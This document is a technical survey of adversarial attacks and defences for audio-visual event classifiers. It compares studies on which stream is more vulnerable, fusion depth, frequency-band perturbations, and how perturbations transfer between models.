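$$w_m=\frac{\exp(\bar v_m/T)}{\sum_k\exp(\bar v_k/T)},\qquad \|\delta_m\|_F\le w_m\,\lambda\,\|x_m\|_F$$

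A low temperature $T$ concentrates the budget on the most vulnerable stream, and a high one divides it evenly. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.5$, with three streams, no stream can receive more than 79% of the budget. This helps explain why the attack beat an even division by only about one point on the undefended model.

VARMAT builds on adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples. To the usual loss on those examples it adds a penalty on the gradients:

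$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta),y\big)+\beta\sum_m\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\|_F$$

The streams with the largest gradients contribute most to the penalty, so training focuses most on them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add this penalty to four existing one-step training methods. They train with λ = 0.01 and test with budgets up to 50 times larger. Robustness here is the share of all test samples that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack.

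The table gives robustness in percent on CMU-MOSEI under PGD. The third variant penalises the full product $v_m$ instead of the gradient alone.

| Base method | Features attacked (λ = 0.5): no penalty | Features attacked: VARMAT | Features attacked: product penalty | Inputs attacked (λ = 0.1): VARMAT | Inputs attacked: product penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76 | 68.49 | 75.83 | 9.58 | 7.15 |
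| FGSM-EP | 63.77 | 68.58 | 74.52 | 50.03 | 29.51 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79 | 67.46 | 74.31 | 39.33 | 13.74 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73 | 65.58 | 72.80 | 53.67 | 2.76 |

The undefended model scores 0% under the same feature attack, so most of the protection comes from adversarial training itself. VARMAT adds another 4 to 13 points. When only one stream is attacked at a time, VARMAT raises robustness most for the more vulnerable streams and roughly preserves it for the others. The paper's headline gains of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 points are its best results on each of three datasets. The last is for AVMNIST, which pairs images of digits with audio and is the closest of the three to audio-visual event recognition. Even with VARMAT, robustness on AVMNIST is between 3% and 11% under PGD at λ = 0.5.

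Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained models on attacks against the video alone, because it was the most vulnerable stream. With three of the four base methods, these models were less robust than those given ordinary adversarial training on all the streams. Penalising only the most vulnerable stream's gradient made models more robust than ordinary training did with all four methods, but less robust than VARMAT did.

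The product penalty seems best only when the attacker perturbs features, where accuracy under attack stays close to clean accuracy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspected that this result was misleading, because the model can lower the penalty by shrinking its features, which also shrinks an attack budget defined as a fraction of their norm. They therefore attacked the inputs instead, and the advantage disappeared.

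The same test shows that robust features do not guarantee a robust classifier. With FGSM-RS, VARMAT's robustness is 68.49% against the feature attack but only 9.58% against the input attack, although λ is five times smaller for the input attack. The input attack may produce values outside the natural range, so it could be harsher than a real one. The comparison also omits models without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much VARMAT helps against input attacks.

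A feature attack bypasses the encoders, so it can also be misleading about which stream is weaker. Suppose a model is equally sensitive to a 10% change in its audio features and in its video features. If a 1% change to the sound moves the audio features by 10%, but the frames must change by 5% to move the video features as much, audio is the weaker stream for an attacker who edits the file. A test that perturbs only features would rate the two as equal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call the perturbations they seek imperceptible, but that word has no clear meaning for features, which nobody sees or hears.

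## What decides which stream is weaker?

Attacking the stream that a classifier relies on more usually does more damage, but reliance can't fully explain which stream is weaker. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers that relied slightly more on the video, yet attacking the audio did several times as much damage as attacking the video. Three other differences between the studies could matter: whether the encoders started from pretrained weights, whether the labels describe sounds or visible actions, and how much each encoder's output changes when its input changes slightly.

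The accuracies below come from separate models trained on audio or video alone, except those for Yang and colleagues' Kinetics-Sounds classifier. Yang and colleagues measured each stream's accuracy by removing the other stream from the fused classifier.

| Study and dataset | Audio encoder / video encoder | Pretraining | Audio alone | Video alone | More damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
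| Tian and Xu, MIT-MUSIC | 1-D convolutional / ResNet18 | video yes, audio none mentioned | 59.6% | 81.7% | video |
| Tian and Xu, Kinetics-Sounds | same | same | 36.0% | 66.1% | video |
| Tian and Xu, AVE | same | same | 29.9% | 65.2% | video |
| Yang and colleagues, Kinetics-Sounds | ResNet18 / ResNet18 | not stated | 48.0% | 23.0% | audio |
| Yang and colleagues, VGGSound | one transformer for both | none | not reported | not reported | audio |
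| Li, Qu and colleagues, AudioSet | convolution with self-attention / R(2+1)D with transformer | not stated | 0.383 mAP | not reported | audio, slightly |
| Li, Qu and colleagues, Kinetics-Sounds | same | not stated | "low" | not reported | video |
| Karren Yang and colleagues, EPIC-Kitchens actions | BN-Inception for every input | not stated | 12.1% | 18.7% (frames) | all near 0% accuracy |
| Zhang, Liang and colleagues, Kinetics-Sounds | AlexNet / VGG | not stated | not reported | not reported | not tested |

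In all four rows that list each stream's accuracy and identify the more damaging attack, the more informative stream was also the weaker one. But three of those rows come from the same design, so the evidence is closer to two independent cases than four.

### Hiding parts of a clip

In the masking test by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, hiding up to 30% of a clip's video lowered accuracy by 12.3 points more than hiding the same share of its audio. They conclude that the classifier relies heavily on the video, though they don't say how much of the clip was hidden to produce the 12.3-point difference. The classifier used VGG for the frames and AlexNet for the sound, although their later description of the models swaps the two networks.

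Hiding both streams at the same moments did more harm than hiding them at different moments. When the hidden moments differ, one stream often still covers what is missing from the other.

The experiment probably understates how much the classifier relies on a stream, because a cello that plays for eight of ten seconds is still easy to recognise. Accuracy stayed above 50% when less than 20% of the clip was hidden. The result also depends on how evenly the evidence is spread over time, since a single bark is easier to hide than a continuous engine noise.

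### When reliance and damage come apart

Yang and colleagues provide a better test, because they both removed and attacked each stream of the same classifiers. They compared ordinary joint training, Gradient Blending, and three versions of their own method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), which enlarges the margin of the less reliable stream and then adjusts each stream's weight. The table shows how many points accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds fell when they removed each stream or attacked it with L2 PGD.

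| Training | Audio removed | Video removed | Audio attacked | Video attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 41.3 | 16.3 | 53.3 | 2.7 |
| Gradient Blending | 27.4 | 22.1 | 54.7 | 4.8 |
| CRMT with mixup | 17.8 | 17.2 | 42.4 | 4.0 |
| CRMT | 16.7 | 19.8 | 43.1 | 7.6 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 13.6 | 21.5 | 29.8 | 6.4 |

In the last two rows, the classifier depends more on the video than on the audio, but the audio attack still does about five times as much damage as the video attack. This suggests that reliance does not decide which stream is weaker. Between joint training and plain CRMT, the damage from removing the audio falls by 60%, while the damage from attacking it falls by only 19%.

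Reliance still seems to have some effect, since the damage from the audio attack falls. But CRMT also changes the encoders and margins, so this drop may have other causes.

### Low reliance did not make the audio safe

The results for Tian and Xu's classifier are hard to explain by reliance alone. On Kinetics-Sounds, adding sound to the frame raised clean accuracy by only 6.3 points, which suggests that the classifier relied mainly on the video. The video-only attack lowered accuracy more, as the reliance explanation predicts, but an audio-only MIM attack with a budget of 0.06 still lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 11.2%.

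This fits the earlier derivation, where the damage depends on how fast the audio part of the score can change rather than on how much it contributes to the score of a clean clip.

Attacking the audio had little effect when the classifier almost stopped using it. Tian and Xu also trained a version with a prototype conformity loss (PCL), which pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. They describe this version as biased towards the video. Its clean accuracy was 64.5%, slightly below the frame-only model's 66.1%, so the sound apparently contributed nothing useful. The same MIM attack lowered accuracy to 63.0% when applied to the audio and to 20.3% when applied to the video. On AVE, this version classified 2 fewer of the 402 test videos correctly under the audio attack.

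A classifier that gained 6 points from the sound lost 61 points when an attacker perturbed the sound, and one that gained nothing from it lost 1.5. Reducing reliance on the sound may not protect a classifier much unless that reliance is close to zero. But PCL may also have made the audio encoder less sensitive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reliance.

### How joint training can neglect a stream

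Research on imbalanced multimodal training suggests how a classifier comes to rely on one stream. Both encoders learn from the same error, which shrinks as soon as either of them can explain the label. For the linear final layer described earlier, the gradient that reaches the video features is

$$\nabla_{\phi_v}\mathcal{L}=W_v^{\top}(p-e_y)$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The audio features receive the same error $p-e_y$ through $W_a$.

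Suppose the classifier must label the clip of the barking dog as either "dog barking" or "siren". Before either encoder has learned anything, the classifier gives "dog barking" a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5. If the audio encoder learns first and raises the score for "dog barking" to 4 above the score for "siren", the error falls to $1/(1+e^4)\approx0.018$. With the same video weights, the video encoder then receives a training signal 28 times weaker, even though it has not learned to recognise a dog.

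The remedies are meant to keep the slower stream learning. Gradient Blending also trains each stream on the task separately, so the video stream still learns from its own errors when the audio stream is correct. On-the-fly Gradient Modulation (OGM-GE), by Peng and colleagues, reduces the updates to the leading stream's encoder. AVSlowFast, an action-recognition network described in MMAction2's *Audio-based Action Recognition Models*, randomly drops the audio branch during training because the two streams have different learning dynamics. When the audio is dropped, the classifier has to predict the label from the video alone.

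Gradient Blending nearly doubled the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' Kinetics-Sounds classifier when it was tested without audio, so the frames evidently contained information that joint training had left unused. Prototypical Modal Rebalance, a later method, helped less, and OGM-GE did not help.

Yang and colleagues argue that imbalance makes a classifier vulnerable in two ways. The neglected stream contributes a smaller margin, and the preferred stream gets a larger integration factor, so changes in its features affect the score more. Only the integration factor can explain why one stream is weaker, because a smaller total margin lowers the minimum budget for both single-stream attacks by the same proportion.

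### Did pretraining make the video more vulnerable?

Pretraining could give one stream an advantage, because its encoder already produces useful features when joint training begins. In Tian and Xu's experiments, the video encoder started from pretrained weights and the video was the weaker stream. They mention no pretraining for the audio encoder and gave it a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the video encoder's rate. If the audio encoder started from random weights, the low rate may have added to its disadvantage. But engineers more often use a lower rate for a pretrained network, so the audio encoder may have been pretrained too.

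Yang and colleagues trained their VGGSound transformer from scratch, and its audio stream was the weaker one. This fits the idea that pretraining makes a stream more vulnerable, but the two studies also differ in their data, encoders and budgets. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they used pretrained encoders in the Kinetics-Sounds classifier with the largest gap between streams.

In a direct comparison on UCF101, a set of action videos, pretraining made a classifier more accurate on clean inputs but much more vulnerable to attack. The classifier took only visual inputs (colour frames, optical flow and the differences between frames). Trained from scratch, it had a clean accuracy of 44.9% and an accuracy of about 40% under L2 attacks. With ResNet18 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, its clean accuracy was 83.1%, but an attack reduced this to 24.7%.

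A transformer pretrained on ImageNet was also fragile. On Kinetics-Sounds, the joint attack lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 8.7%, while the ResNet18 classifier's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 26.8%. This is weaker evidence because the architecture changed along with the pretraining. Testing this explanation requires pretraining only one stream, which Yang and colleagues did not do in either comparison.

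### Sounds or visible actions

Li, Qu and colleagues attribute their conflicting results to what each dataset's labels describe. The two streams were about equally vulnerable on AudioSet, whose labels name sounds. On Kinetics-Sounds, which the researchers consider mainly a video task, the results depended almost entirely on the video.

The type of label can change which input is more useful. Karren Yang and colleagues predict both a verb and a noun for each EPIC-Kitchens clip, using the same recordings and encoder design. Sound alone is about as accurate as frames alone for verbs (40.7% and 39.6%) but much less accurate for nouns (20.6% and 35.4%). Removing sound from the three-input model lowers accuracy by 5.1 points on verbs and 2.9 on nouns, whereas removing frames lowers it by 3.2 and 10.7. It is easier to hear that someone is chopping than what they are chopping. But the attacks reduced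 accuracy to almost zero for every input, so the experiment can't show whether the label also changes which stream is weaker.

Labels also don't explain the results on Kinetics-Sounds. Its classes are actions, many of them audible. Yang and colleagues found the audio stream weaker on this dataset, but Li, Qu and colleagues found the video stream weaker, as did Tian and Xu.

The comparison by Li, Qu and colleagues also changes the amount of training data along with the labels. Their audio encoder had about two million training clips on AudioSet and 22,107 on Kinetics-Sounds, which may be too few for a sound network to learn well. According to MMAction2, an audio-only ResNet18 without pretraining gets 13.7% on Kinetics-400, which has 400 action classes. Pretraining the video encoder on a large video collection would help explain its part in the 86.5% accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds, but Li, Qu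 and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

Vulnerability also varies between sounds in the same dataset. On AudioSet, Li, Qu and colleagues found that simple sounds such as sirens, bells and crying children withstood attacks better than traffic or machinery. They link this to convexity, which they measure by creating 2,000 mixtures, each combining the features of two clips from the same class, and counting how many the classifier still assigns to that class. Classes with higher counts tended to lose less performance under attack. A dataset's overall result can therefore depend on its mix of sounds.

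### Steep encoders or generous budgets

A steep audio encoder would explain why CRMT could shift reliance to the video without making the video the weaker stream. But Yang and colleagues' heat maps show only the vulnerability indicator or the ratio between the two streams' indicators. The indicator is this steepness multiplied by the integration factor, so a high value could come from either factor.

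Steepness is also hard to separate from the attack budget. Doubling an encoder's response per unit of input has the same effect as doubling the attacker's budget, at least for small perturbations. Yang and colleagues' audio attacker may have had two to four times the video attacker's budget per input value, based on the conversion in the previous section. Part of the audio encoder's apparent steepness could therefore come from the units used for the two budgets.

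In at least one comparison, the training method is an unlikely cause of the conflict. Tian and Xu's defence keeps audio and video features dissimilar and cleans them using stored examples. In their tests on Kinetics-Sounds, a model with this defence lost 26.6 points under the audio-only MIM attack and 55.3 under the video-only attack. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, a model with the same defence lost 31.3 points under the audio-only attack and 5.1 under the video-only attack. The weaker stream changed from video to audio although the defence was the same, so the remaining possible causes are the encoders, their pretraining, the input formats and the attack budgets.

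These causes cannot be separated using the published data, because they change together from study to study. An experimenter could separate them by training the same pair of encoders on the same Kinetics-Sounds clips four times, with neither encoder pretrained, only the audio encoder, only the video encoder, or both. Removing each stream in turn would show how much the classifier relies on it. Finding the smallest successful perturbation, in decibels for the sound and grey levels for the frames, would show how vulnerable each stream is. If pretraining the video encoder made video the weaker stream even in classifiers that relied equally on both, reliance could not be the reason.

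## How do the fusion design and the frequency band change the damage?

In the one study that compared several depths of fusion on AudioSet, by Li, Ma and colleagues, audio attacks did less damage to classifiers that combined the audio and video streams late. Perturbing low frequencies also did more damage than perturbing high ones. Both findings are less certain than they look, because the late-fusion model was also the largest and some of the attacks were probably much weaker than their perturbation budgets allowed.

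### Four depths of fusion

Li, Ma and colleagues built four AudioSet classifiers from similar parts. Ten convolutional layers process the sound's spectrogram, followed by two transformer blocks that use information from the whole clip to interpret each moment. A pretrained network extracts features from the video frames. The classifiers differ in where they combine these features with the audio.

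The attacker computes a universal audio perturbation with an L2 budget of 0.3 and leaves the video clean.

| Design | Where the video joins | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | with the spectrogram | 0.41 | 0.07 | 83% |
| Middle 1 | presumably before the transformer blocks | 0.41 | 0.19 | 54% |
| Middle 2 | presumably after the transformer blocks | 0.44 | 0.21 | 52% |
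| Late | two full models, predictions combined | 0.44 | 0.27 | 39% |

Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that classifiers are more robust when fusion happens deeper in the network. Their results for the early and late designs support this, but the two middle designs are hard to tell apart. Middle 2 has the higher mAP after the attack, but its mAP drops slightly more (0.23 against 0.22), and they don't report how much results vary between training runs.

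### Why late fusion might help

In the early-fusion design, the clean video features pass through the whole audio network together with the perturbed sound, so by the final layer there may be no feature that depends on the video alone. Karren Yang and colleagues give the same explanation for their preliminary test results. They argue that late fusion mostly shields the clean inputs while the model extracts their features.

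With late fusion, the cross-stream constant $\tau_{va}$ in the earlier bound for intermediate fusion is zero, so an audio attacker can affect the score only through its audio part.

Karren Yang and colleagues tested the idea on UCF101 by treating two to five frames of a video as separate inputs and attacking one of them. A network that joined the frames at the start was much less robust than one that processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs. On MOSI, a set of videos with speech and text, transformers that mixed the inputs early also did worse than late-fusion models.

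Late fusion alone is not enough to protect a classifier, though. The same group's mean-fusion model on EPIC-Kitchens also used late fusion, and attacking one input still reduced its action accuracy to zero. Li, Ma and colleagues measure mAP, which can stay high even when accuracy falls sharply, so many of their late-fusion classifier's top predictions may also have become wrong.

The advantage doesn't hold for every task either. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) compares early and late fusion in object detectors that combine a camera image with LiDAR, a laser measurement of distance. Early fusion was usually more robust, although the difference was negligible for three of the four kinds of attack. Early fusion might be more useful there than for a spectrogram and a video, because a depth map and an image can be lined up point by point.

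### The late-fusion model was also the largest

Li, Ma and colleagues point out that early fusion needs the fewest parameters and late fusion the most. Their late-fusion classifier has a complete second branch, including two extra transformer layers for the video, so the comparison changes model size as well as fusion depth. An experimenter could separate the two effects by widening the early-fusion network, or narrowing both late-fusion branches, until the parameter counts match.

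The designs also differ in how much they learned from the video. The audio network alone reaches an mAP of 0.392. Adding the frames improved this by only about 0.02 in the early and Middle 1 designs, and by about 0.05 in the other two. A classifier that has learned little from the video has little other information to use when the audio is misleading. This can't be the whole explanation, because Middle 1 gained no more from the video than the early design did and still kept almost three times as much mAP under attack.

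### What the clean video added

Li, Ma and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on three audio-only networks: a plain convolutional network (ResNet), a convolutional network with an added recurrent layer that processes the sound in order (CRNN), and their own audio branch with transformer blocks (CSN).

| Model | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, audio only | 0.352 | 0.214 | 0.138 |
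| CRNN, audio only | 0.356 | 0.183 | 0.173 |
| CSN, audio only | 0.392 | 0.221 | 0.171 |
| CSN with video, late fusion | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.170 |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging fusion. Adding the video raises mAP by about 0.05 both with and without an attack, so the clean video gave the classifier a higher starting point but did not reduce the absolute drop in mAP. Under attack, the two middle designs did no better than the network without video, and the early-fusion classifier did far worse, at 0.07.

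ResNet lost the least, and Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that convolutional layers are robust. But they also suspect that ResNet's shortcut connections, which carry signals past some of the layers, obscure the gradients. If so, the gradients would guide the attack poorly, and a different kind of attack might find perturbations that work as well on ResNet as on the other models.

### Low frequencies, high frequencies and halves of a clip

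Li, Ma and colleagues attacked CSN without video, restricting the perturbation to certain frequency bands or to one half of the clip, to find out which parts of the sound are most vulnerable. They don't state the frequency range of the 64 bands. If it is 0 to 8,000 Hz, the lowest 20 bands extend to about 900 Hz and the next 20 to about 2,700 Hz.

| Where the perturbation may go | mAP at L2 ε = 0.1 | mAP at L2 ε = 0.3 |
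|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| Everywhere | 0.262 | 0.104 |
| Bands 0–20 | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| Bands 20–40 | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| Bands 40–64 | 0.266 | 0.121 |
| First half of the clip | 0.274 | 0.171 |
| Second half of the clip | 0.272 | 0.169 |

Attacking the lowest bands did the most damage at both L2 budgets, and attacking the highest bands did the least, although the highest group contains four more bands. Under an L-infinity budget, the choice of bands made little difference. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the L-infinity attack. Changing all 25,600 entries by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 48, which is 160 times the larger L2 budget.

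They also infer that low frequencies contribute more to the network's accuracy. The attack can't show this, because it measures how sensitive the network is to changes in a band. Measuring the contribution would require removing the band from clean clips. How much the network relies on a band can differ from how vulnerable it is to attacks on that band, as it does for whole streams.

The two halves of the clip were almost equally vulnerable, which is unsurprising because a labelled sound can occur anywhere in the ten seconds. Leaving one half clean helped surprisingly little. At ε = 0.1, perturbing half the clip did more than 90% of the damage of perturbing all of it. CSN weights the moments of a clip by learned importance before classifying it, so perhaps the perturbed half received most of the weight.

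### A restricted attack that beat the unrestricted one

At ε = 0.1, the attack on the lowest 20 bands reduced mAP to 0.192, compared with 0.262 for the attack on all 64. The attack on bands 20–40 also reduced mAP more than the full attack, and both results recur at ε = 0.3. These results are unexpected if the band-limited attacks are restricted versions of the full attack. Any perturbation they can make is also allowed in the full attack, so a perfect search over all the bands would raise the training loss at least as much.

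The most likely explanation is that the search over all the bands stopped too early. Li, Ma and colleagues take ε/0.01 steps of length 0.01, so ten steps at ε = 0.1. If the attacker starts from zero, the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget only when all ten steps point in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, it would typically get to about $\sqrt{10}\times0.01\approx0.03$, a third of the way. When the attacker can change only the low bands, the steps may point in more similar directions.

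A more recent attack on audio-only classifiers shows that PGD can miss a better perturbation within its budget. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) multiply each frequency band by one factor for the whole clip. With a budget of 1, the attacker can set every factor to zero, which blanks the spectrogram. The classifier would then give every clip the same label and get nearly all of them wrong. PGD did not reliably find this solution, even though it had only 64 or 128 factors to choose.

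Another possible factor is that the attacker raises the average loss, but the table reports mAP, which does not always fall when the loss rises. The full attack may therefore have raised the loss more than the low-band attack did but reduced mAP less.

Alternatively, "0–20" could refer to the bands the attacker had to leave alone, since the paper describes perturbations that "mask out" frequencies. The figure captions suggest otherwise, as one reads "Low Freq Noise (0-20)". This reading would reverse the finding about low frequencies, but it would not resolve the puzzle, because the attacker would still have only 44 of the 64 bands. A mask that also erased the clip's own sound in the masked bands would resolve it, since the network would then lose information as well. The masks are modelled on SpecAugment, a training technique that does erase parts of the spectrogram.

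A second discrepancy affects the fusion results. The full attack on CSN at ε = 0.3 leaves an mAP of 0.104 in the frequency tests but 0.221 in the encoder comparison, although the clean score is 0.392 in both. Every restricted attack in the table lowers the mAP below 0.221, even those that leave half the clip clean. An unrestricted attack should do at least as much damage, so the encoder comparison probably used a weaker attack. The fusion comparison probably did too, because its late-fusion result is also 0.221. A stronger attack might lower all four fusion scores, possibly by different amounts.

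All these attackers also had the gradients of the model they attacked, so the results don't show whether a perturbation computed on one fusion design transfers to another.

### Which sounds survive

Results vary widely across the 527 classes included in the average. The next table shows average precision, in percent, for some of the classes that Li, Ma and colleagues list for CSN without video at ε = 0.1.

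| Class | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 42.2 | 41.6 |
| Speech | 76.5 | 60.5 |
| Music | 80.5 | 54.7 |
| Emergency vehicle | 86.9 | 50.6 |
| Siren | 84.9 | 41.6 |
| Civil defence siren | 85.1 | 4.3 |
| Change ringing (church bells) | 86.5 | 0.2 |
| Mosquito | 61.2 | 11.4 |
| Sizzle | 71.4 | 2.2 |
| Mains hum | 24.1 | 0.4 |

Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that scores for speech and music stay relatively high under attack because the network was trained on so many examples of them. The measure may also contribute, because a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the class's share of the test clips. If a quarter of the clips contained speech, a classifier that had lost all information about the sounds would still score about 25% on speech, but close to zero on a rare sound.

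They also observe that performance tends to drop sharply on classes with high-frequency sounds. Mosquitoes and sizzling fit this pattern, but performance on mains hum, a low-frequency sound, fell almost to zero.

Their explanation for the sine wave is that well-defined sounds resist attack. This resembles the later finding of Li, Qu and colleagues that sirens and bells are more robust than traffic, but the table only partly supports that finding. Church bells were among the highest-scoring classes before the attack but had the lowest score in the table after it, and the score for the civil defence siren fell far more than the score for sirens in general.

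### Five ways to combine two feature vectors

Tian and Xu varied the fusion operation but kept its depth fixed. Each of their classifiers combines the finished audio features $f_a$ and video features $f_v$ just before the final layer. Karren Yang and colleagues built a fusion layer as a defence, but Tian and Xu did not choose their operators for that purpose.

The table gives accuracy in percent on MIT-MUSIC under FGSM, apparently with a budget of 0.06 per stream. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a learned linear layer.

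| Operator | Fused features | Clean | Audio-only | Video-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $f_a+f_v$ | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
| Concatenation | $[f_a;\,f_v]$ | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| FiLM | $\alpha(f_a)\cdot f_v+f_a$ | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |
| Gated sum | $\sigma(f_a)\cdot f_v+\sigma(f_v)\cdot f_a$ | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
| Gated concatenation | $[\sigma(f_a)\cdot f_v;\ \sigma(f_v)\cdot f_a]$ | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |

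Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the streams during fusion makes a classifier less robust to joint attacks. FiLM fits this explanation because the sound can rescale the video features or reverse their sign. But the plain sum is a counterexample, since it has no interaction and still does much worse than gated concatenation, in which each stream multiplies the other.

The results fit better if designs are distinguished by whether the final layer has separate weights for the two streams. Concatenation allows separate weights, so training can give small ones to a less reliable stream. When the streams are summed, they share the same weights, and the encoders would have to produce smaller features to get the same effect. Since the sound was the less informative stream, this might explain why concatenation helps so much against the audio-only attack and not at all against the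 video-only attack.

The gates probably have less effect than one would expect from the formulas. Both encoders end by setting negative values to zero, so the sigmoid of their outputs is always between 0.5 and 1. An attack on the sound can therefore change a gated video feature by at most a factor of two, which may be why each gated version behaves much like its plain counterpart.

### What 104 test videos can show

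The test set is large enough to separate the two best operators from the rest, but not to rank all five. Under the joint attack, the classifier with concatenation labels 16 of the 104 videos correctly and the one with the sum labels 4. Both are tested on the same videos, so the comparison depends only on those that one labels correctly and the other doesn't. In the least favourable case, where the two have no correct videos in common, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the sum and concatenation have the widest gap among the ten possible pairs.

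Of the other operators, gated concatenation gets 14 videos right under the joint attack, the gated sum 5 and FiLM 4. Differences of one or two videos are too small to be meaningful, so concatenation has no demonstrated advantage over its gated version. Under the video-only attack, all five operators get between 41 and 47 videos right, which is too close to rank them.

These calculations account for variation from the choice of test videos, but not for random variation between training runs. Tian and Xu mention no repeated runs, and with only 312 training videos, a second run of the same design could easily give a different count. The ranking also depends on the use of FGSM, since under the joint MIM attack the classifier with concatenation gets no videos right and loses its lead over the sum.

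## Do these attacks work without access to the model, or through the air?

Perturbations computed on one audio-visual event classifier can fool others, but the strongest evidence comes from joint attacks on very similar models. No published study appears to have played an attack on an event classifier through a loudspeaker.

An attacker who doesn't have the victim model's parameters can compute the perturbation on another model, called the source model, and use it against the victim. If the attack works, the perturbation has transferred. Transfer is possible because networks trained on the same task often rely on similar features, so a change that stops one from detecting a bark may stop another.

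### Eight similar classifiers

Zhang and colleagues trained eight classifiers on Kinetics-Sounds, one for each combination of two audio encoders, two video encoders and two fusion operations (sum and concatenation). They computed FGSM perturbations using one classifier. The attack succeeded on 78.3% of clips against that classifier and on an average of 31.7% against the other seven.

The lower figure, 31.7%, may reflect very little transfer, because it includes clips the victim models would have misclassified without an attack. Tian and Xu's fused classifier, also trained on 27 classes of Kinetics-Sounds, got 27.6% of clean clips wrong. If the seven victims were about as accurate, the transferred perturbations added only about four percentage points.

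Attacks transferred better when the attacker made several copies of the clip, hid random parts of each, and calculated the gradient from all of them. Hiding parts of the audio added up to 3.8 points, hiding parts of the video 9.3, and hiding parts of both 13.8. This presumably helps because a perturbation that works on many incomplete copies depends less on how the source model responds to any one moment.

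### Persistent features and mismatched streams

Zhang and colleagues then added two terms to the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{\delta_a,\delta_v}\ \mathcal{L}-\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_R-\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_M$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_R$ measures how much the features change over time. For each moment, the attacker averages the audio encoder's features into one number, then takes the variance of these numbers across the clip. The attacker does the same for the video and adds the two variances. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_R$ is meant to steer the perturbation towards features that persist, such as those of a dog that stays in view, on the theory that other models use them too. The average is a crude measure because changes in different features can cancel out. If one feature rises from 1 to 3 while another falls from 3 to 1, their average stays at 2 and the variance is zero.

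The term $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the cosine similarity between the audio and video features, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Lowering it makes the features of the two streams less alike. The printed formula divides the dot product by its own absolute value, which would always give 1 or −1, so the paper presumably uses the ordinary cosine similarity described in its text.

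Their evidence for this term is that, across four existing attacks, transfer was higher when the similarity was lower. But a more damaging attack might lower the similarity as a side effect of distorting the features. It is also unclear what the similarity means in a classifier that concatenates its features, since audio and video features at the same position need not represent the same thing.

The combined method had an average success rate of 95.2% across all eight models, including the source model. Even if every attack on the source model succeeded, the average on the other seven was at least 94.5%. The models' errors on unaltered clips can't explain a rate this high. The two terms may not account for all of this success, because the method also scales, blurs, masks and mixes copies of the clip.

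Zhang and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget. FGSM changes every input value by nearly the full budget, yet it transferred poorly. If it had the same budget, then the budget was probably not so large that any disturbance would fool the classifier.

Iterated FGSM transferred worse to other models as the number of steps grew, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the source model. Adding momentum, which is meant to prevent this overfitting, lowered the success rate by 2.3 points in one case. The attack that works best with access to the model may therefore be a poor choice without it.

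### Several source models

When the attacker computed the perturbation on seven of the models together, Zhang and colleagues' three methods (one for each new term and one combining both) succeeded against the eighth model on every clip. FGSM also improved, with an average success rate of 79.9% against the models that concatenate their features.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. For every victim model, one of the seven source models had the same two encoder designs and differed only in its fusion operation. An attacker targeting a commercial classifier would probably not have such a similar model or the same training clips.

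A harder test used VideoLLaMA2, a language model that accepts sound and video. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations for 100 clips on their conventional classifiers, then asked VideoLLaMA2 to name the main object making the sound. Their method fooled it on 74 clips, compared with 41 for PAM, the strongest existing attack they tried. They don't report how many of the clips it answered correctly without the perturbations, so the 74 may include clips it would have got wrong anyway, but those wouldn't explain the difference between the methods.

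All of these attacks perturb both streams. When Zhang and colleagues hide only audio or only video, they do so in the copies used to calculate the gradient, and the perturbation still covers both streams. The results therefore don't show whether an audio-only or video-only perturbation would transfer.

### Transfer between sound-only classifiers

No one seems to have published tests of whether attacks on only the audio or only the video transfer between audio-visual event classifiers. The closest evidence comes from audio-only classifiers, where transfer rates range from almost zero to about 70%.

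Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, attacked five models trained on the same 41 classes, using two methods that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Both methods succeeded almost every time on the model used to create the perturbation, with perturbations at least 40 decibels below the sound. The perturbations worked much less often on other models. The highest transfer rate between two models was 9.96%, or 49 of 492 perturbed clips. At most one perturbation in 492 transferred from any spectrogram model to the one model that takes a waveform.

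White noise, which requires no model, changed 21% of the labels at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. It was much louder than the transferred perturbations, so the comparison doesn't show that transfer is useless. The smallest perturbation that works on one model barely crosses that model's decision boundary, so a slight difference in another model's boundary can make it fail.

In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), perturbations transferred less between networks that used MFCCs, a compact summary of the spectrum, than between networks that used fuller spectrograms.

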